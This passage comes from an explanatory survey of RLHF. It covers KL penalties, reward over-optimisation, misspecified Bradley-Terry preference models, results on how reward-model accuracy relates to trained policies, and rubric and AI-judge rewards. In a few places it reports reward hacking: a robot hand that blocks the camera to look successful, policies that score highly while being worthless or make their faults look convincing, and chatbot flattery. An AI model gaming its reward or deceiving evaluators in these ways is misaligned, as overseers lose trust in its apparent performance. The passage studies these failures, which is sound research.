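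For larger steps, how well the KL penalty works depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when very large errors are sufficiently rare, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality as far as developers like. If large errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. Suppose a worthless response has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model and a mistaken score of 1,000. Raising its chance to 1% adds 10 to the average score but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. Very large errors appeared to be sufficiently rare in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured, but this may not hold for later sources of reward.

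The KL penalty also doesn't make the score more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's fitted score but did not measurably improve its true score. In their experiments, it therefore had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The fitted score keeps rising after the true score has peaked, so developers need separate human judgements during training to see when to stop.

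New human judgements can correct the score for the kinds of responses the policy now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses and training a new reward model. In the first round, the true score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the original model each time helped most. When training continued from a policy that had already over-optimised, better reward models often failed to repair it.

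Repeated collection also lets developers use what they have learned about the responses' quality to choose new pairs, whereas Aouad and colleagues found slow growth under the assumption that developers choose every pair in advance. But the improvements in Wolf and colleagues' experiments levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), and a larger reward model provided all the labels. Human annotators would also have to recognise the faults in each new policy's responses, which is harder when the policy has learned to make them look convincing.

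## How much a wrong preference model harms the trained system

RLHF has produced useful chatbots even though researchers have found exceptions to most of its assumptions. This supports a general defence of the Bradley-Terry model, with three premises:

1. Every preference model is wrong in some way.
2. Systems trained with the Bradley-Terry model work well.
3. If the model's errors did serious harm, those systems would not work well.

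If all three premises are true, the errors do no serious harm. The first is true but leaves open how wrong the model is. The second is largely true. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit RLHF with letting people communicate goals they could not write as a formula. Their survey also lists failures in deployed models, including invented facts, flattery and leaks of private information. It does not trace these failures to the preference model, and flattery also occurs in models trained without RLHF.

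The third premise is the weak one, because other parts of the process, such as the training that comes first, can make a system work well despite a bad preference model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, averaged 54.1 on nine tests after fine-tuning on example answers alone, and 60.3 after DPO. If the preference model had added nothing, the system would still have averaged 54.1.

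Developers also choose annotators and data. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers. A single shared reward will fit such a group better than it would fit the public. Filtering test data can have a similar effect. The factuality section of *RewardBench 2* includes a response only if two language models agree on whether it is accurate, which removes many of the cases where judges would differ.

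Evaluation can also hide a misfit if it relies on the same kind of judgement as training. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The annotators saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object. Anyone judging the finished robot from the same camera would have called it a success. Likewise, if annotators prefer confident answers, even wrong ones, a chatbot that has learned to sound confident will win more votes in the final test.

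RLHF has produced useful systems despite its inaccurate preference model, but we can't tell from that success how much better they would be with a more accurate one.

### When a small misfit causes a small error

If every fitted score is within ε of the true one, the harm is at most proportional to the error. Any policy's average fitted score is then within ε of its average true score. The trained policy does at least as well as any other on the fitted scores, so on the true scores it can fall short of the best policy by at most 2ε. The same bound holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on the scores.

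The guarantee requires small errors on every response the policy could write. A preference model that predicts people's choices almost perfectly may still have large errors on some of those responses.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of from comparisons. They prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

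In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more when a hidden parameter θ is high, and low numbers earn more when it is low. Under the assumed model, people choose better-paid numbers more often. Suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are also a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. This quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, and the KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour is only about 0.013. But if the data consist of a single choice in that interval, someone using the assumed model would infer that θ is close to 1, when the correct inference is that it is below 0.001.

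Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the observed choices. It is even harder to reproduce in RLHF. An annotator has only two options, and neither can be a billion times as likely as a sensible model predicts unless that model gave it a probability of one in a billion or less.

Their main result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour

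This requires that one set of reward parameters fit the data better than any other, and that the log-probability of each choice curve downwards by at least c as the parameters change (strong log-concavity). Roughly, the second condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

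Neither condition holds automatically for language models. Many settings of a network's weights give identical scores, so the result could apply to the scores but not to the weights. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, although developers can fix this by setting one score to zero. When one response wins a comparison with probability p, the curvature in the score gap is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when one response wins 99% of the time.

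If annotators choose the better response 99% of the time and the model predicts 99.9%, the KL divergence is 0.014 and the fitted gap is too small by 2.3. Near an even split, where annotators choose the better response 50% of the time instead of the predicted 58%, the same divergence changes the gap by only 0.34. Proportionate error is therefore plausible for close pairs but much less so for lopsided ones.

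Hong and colleagues also tested their result on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. For the human test, they trained a program to imitate ten players, then tried models of behaviour that mixed this program with a near-optimal player. The error in the inferred reward fell as the imitation program's share rose, which is good evidence that the error shrinks smoothly across this series of models. But the last model in the series was the imitation program itself, which had generated the data. The unknown reward was also a single number, the position of the landing pad, whereas a reward model for text can be wrong in far more ways.

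### Misfits that leave the best policy unchanged

An error in the scores does no harm if training still leads to the same policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors have this property for the standard models of behaviour, assuming unlimited data:

| Assumed model of behaviour | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None |
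| Boltzmann rationality: people take an action with probability proportional to e^(β × value) | A wrong β leaves the ranking of all policies intact. The best policies also stay the same if people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximal causal entropy: people maximise reward while keeping their actions as random as possible | A wrong weight on randomness leaves the ranking of all policies intact |

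When people choose between two actions, Boltzmann rationality is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, and β measures how consistently they choose. If annotators are less consistent than developers assume, every score shrinks by the same factor and the order of the scores stays the same. Training with a KL penalty then changes the policy less, but developers can correct this by reducing the penalty's weight, λ.

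The more favourable result, about people who usually take the best action, doesn't carry over to pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. If they chose among all three at once, most would choose A and the fitted scores would put A first, but scores fitted to pairwise comparisons put B first. Skalse and Abate's theory requires that the assumed model can reproduce the observed behaviour, and a Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the three pairwise preference rates in this example.

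Skalse and Abate also found in 2022 that the standard models tolerate no error in the discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee similar policies. They had supposed in 2022 that a small error would still lead to similar policies.

Suppose that entering a room earns 900 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900, so the two amounts cancel and don't affect a person's behaviour. With a factor of 0.91, each visit loses 10 points. An algorithm that assumes 0.90 could infer a reward that includes these amounts. That reward would fit the behaviour perfectly but would be a poor guide for a system using 0.91.

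Hong and colleagues, by contrast, bound the harm from a wrong discount factor. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, which rules out hidden amounts like these. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

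Their own measure has the opposite weakness, because it adjusts every reward to a standard size and so gives reversing a trivial preference as much weight as reversing an important one. This helps explain their most pessimistic theorem, that for any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can go with almost the largest possible error in the reward. Two people who choose A over B 50.1% and 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Yet getting the order wrong would do either of them very little harm.

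The discount result doesn't affect single chatbot replies, which have no later steps, but it is more relevant to conversations and agents. For example, *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people who plan only a few steps ahead. Such a person walks to a nearby reward because the larger one is further away than they plan. An algorithm that assumes noisy but far-sighted choices infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

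### Reward-model accuracy and the trained policy

These theorems describe the worst case. To see what usually happens, researchers compare reward models with the policies trained on them. They usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the better response higher.

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will pick from finished responses. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it chose.

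Training policies with 17 reward models gave a different result. The weakest produced worse policies, but all those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 led to similar ones. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped. These had usually started from a different language model than the policy or been trained on different kinds of prompts. A developer who downloads the top reward model on a leaderboard may therefore do worse than one who uses its recipe to train a reward model from their own language model.

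Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify one reason. A policy learns from the differences between the scores of the responses it writes. If the reward model gives all of them nearly the same score, training has little to work with, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to:

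1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, a strong reward model stood in for human judgement. They altered a copy of it so that it still ordered every pair correctly but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. Training with this copy improved the policy much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Of those, the one with the highest variance, 0.63, ordered only 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly. After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

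The negative correlation partly reflects the experiment's design, which compared only a handful of reward models, including one deliberately made accurate but with low variance. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because the true score levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could then start to fall. Among publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

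The choice of preference model can change reward variance, and therefore how fast the policy learns, in ways that accuracy tests would not detect. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve can leave every pair of responses in the same order while widening some reward gaps and narrowing others. The policy would then learn faster on some prompts and more slowly on others.

Two reward models can also prefer the same response for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges that write an explanation before choosing. The judges' accuracy was 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark and just as close on two others. But when each judge was used to train a copy of the same policy, one copy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

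Lai and colleagues looked for cases where a judge made the correct choice but gave an unsound explanation. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On the first benchmark, the judge that caused the collapse gave unsound explanations for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge.

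An explanation may not reveal what caused a choice, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and compared the judges' explanations with them. But the difference in the trained policies doesn't depend on that grading, and it shows that similar accuracy can lead to very different results.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that reward errors can harm training, help it or make no difference. A measure that accounted for the harm predicted the quality of trained models better than accuracy did. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its tests, which use individual users' criteria, predict the quality of trained policies better than other benchmarks do.

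### Changing only the preference model

None of these studies isolates the Bradley-Terry assumption, because their reward models also differ in other ways. Zhang and Ranganath come closest. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's dataset and on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which people ranked the replies. A judge model relabelled all the comparisons and later measured how often each trained policy beat the original.

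They got the rewards in three ways: from a Bradley-Terry reward model, from a model that reads both responses together and needs no hidden scores, and from the judge itself. For each, they tried three ways of turning win probabilities into rewards and four strengths of KL penalty. The table gives the best result from these 12 settings:

| Source of reward | Accuracy, Anthropic | Best win rate, Anthropic | Accuracy, OpenAssistant | Best win rate, OpenAssistant |
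|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 81.4% | 70.5% | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| Model without hidden scores | 85.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.1% |
| The judge itself | – | 68.4% | – | 66.7% |

On Anthropic's data, dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption raised accuracy by almost four points but did not improve the best policy. Taking rewards directly from the judge that had produced the labels, which eliminated any misfit, gave no advantage either. Across all the settings, the win rate was related to the training loss (p = 0.00008) but not detectably to the source of the reward (p = 0.968), so how well the optimisation went mattered more than which preference model supplied the rewards.

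This is the best direct support for the view that misfit matters little, but optimisation was so unreliable that it could have hidden a moderate benefit from a better-fitting preference model. In one setting, changing only the strength of the KL penalty moved the win rate from 69% to 42%. The labels also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't test how people depart from the Bradley-Terry rule. As better algorithms make training more reliable, the effect of the preference model could become easier to detect.

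Other comparisons, such as those testing Sun and colleagues' classifiers and Huang and colleagues' cyclic term, also found small or mixed effects. The harm is clearest when researchers construct data that violates the preference model's assumptions, as with the split votes over warm and blunt replies.

### Checkable rewards, rubrics and AI judges

Developers increasingly train models with rewards that don't come directly from human comparisons. If most training moves to such rewards, the faults of the Bradley-Terry model will matter less.

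The case for doing without a preference model is strongest for tasks that a computer can check. A program that marks a mathematics answer right or wrong doesn't need to assume anything about how people choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, as a Bradley-Terry method. That is accurate when the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but GRPO can also use the program's marks, in which case there is no preference model.

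Automatic checks still rely on the assumption from control engineering that the measured score is worth maximising, but a program can pass every test and be impossible to maintain. Developers also have to decide how to score partly correct answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that rewarding them can slow learning, so a scale that seems fairer to a person may be worse for training.

A written rubric replaces an annotator's overall choice between responses with a list of criteria, such as "acknowledges the user's worry" and "gives a practical suggestion". People can then see the standard and dispute it. But adding up points across criteria assumes that strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another, at a fixed rate that suits every user. Whoever writes the rubric sets that rate, whereas a reward model estimates it from annotators' choices.

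AI judges keep more of the original assumptions, because many of them learn from human preferences. Lai and colleagues trained theirs partly on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and rewarded a judge only when it picked the right response and gave a sound explanation. When their larger judge was trained on the choices alone, 47% of its correct choices had unsound explanations. Rewarding sound explanations as well reduced this to 29% and improved the policies the judge trained. But the method still treats one response in each pair as right, even where annotators disagreed because their tastes differed.

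| Source of reward | What developers no longer have to assume | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | People choose by a known rule, and their choices fit one scale | Passing the check is the goal, and average results are worth maximising |
| Written rubric | Overall choices reveal hidden scores | Points for different qualities add up, and one set of weights suits everyone |
| AI judge trained on preferences | A person can judge each new response | The original preferences were stable and shared, and the judge applies them correctly to new text |

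Lai and colleagues consider RLHF indispensable for subjective tasks, such as advising a nervous presenter, where no program can check the answer. Developers usually want the same model to give good advice and solve mathematics problems, so they may combine both kinds of reward in one training run. If a correct proof receives 1 point and a warm reply scores 1.1 points higher than a blunt one, the policy gains slightly more from choosing the warm reply than from getting the proof right. The 1.1-point gap means only that three-quarters of annotators preferred the warm reply, so developers still have to decide how much weight to give that preference relative to a correct proof.
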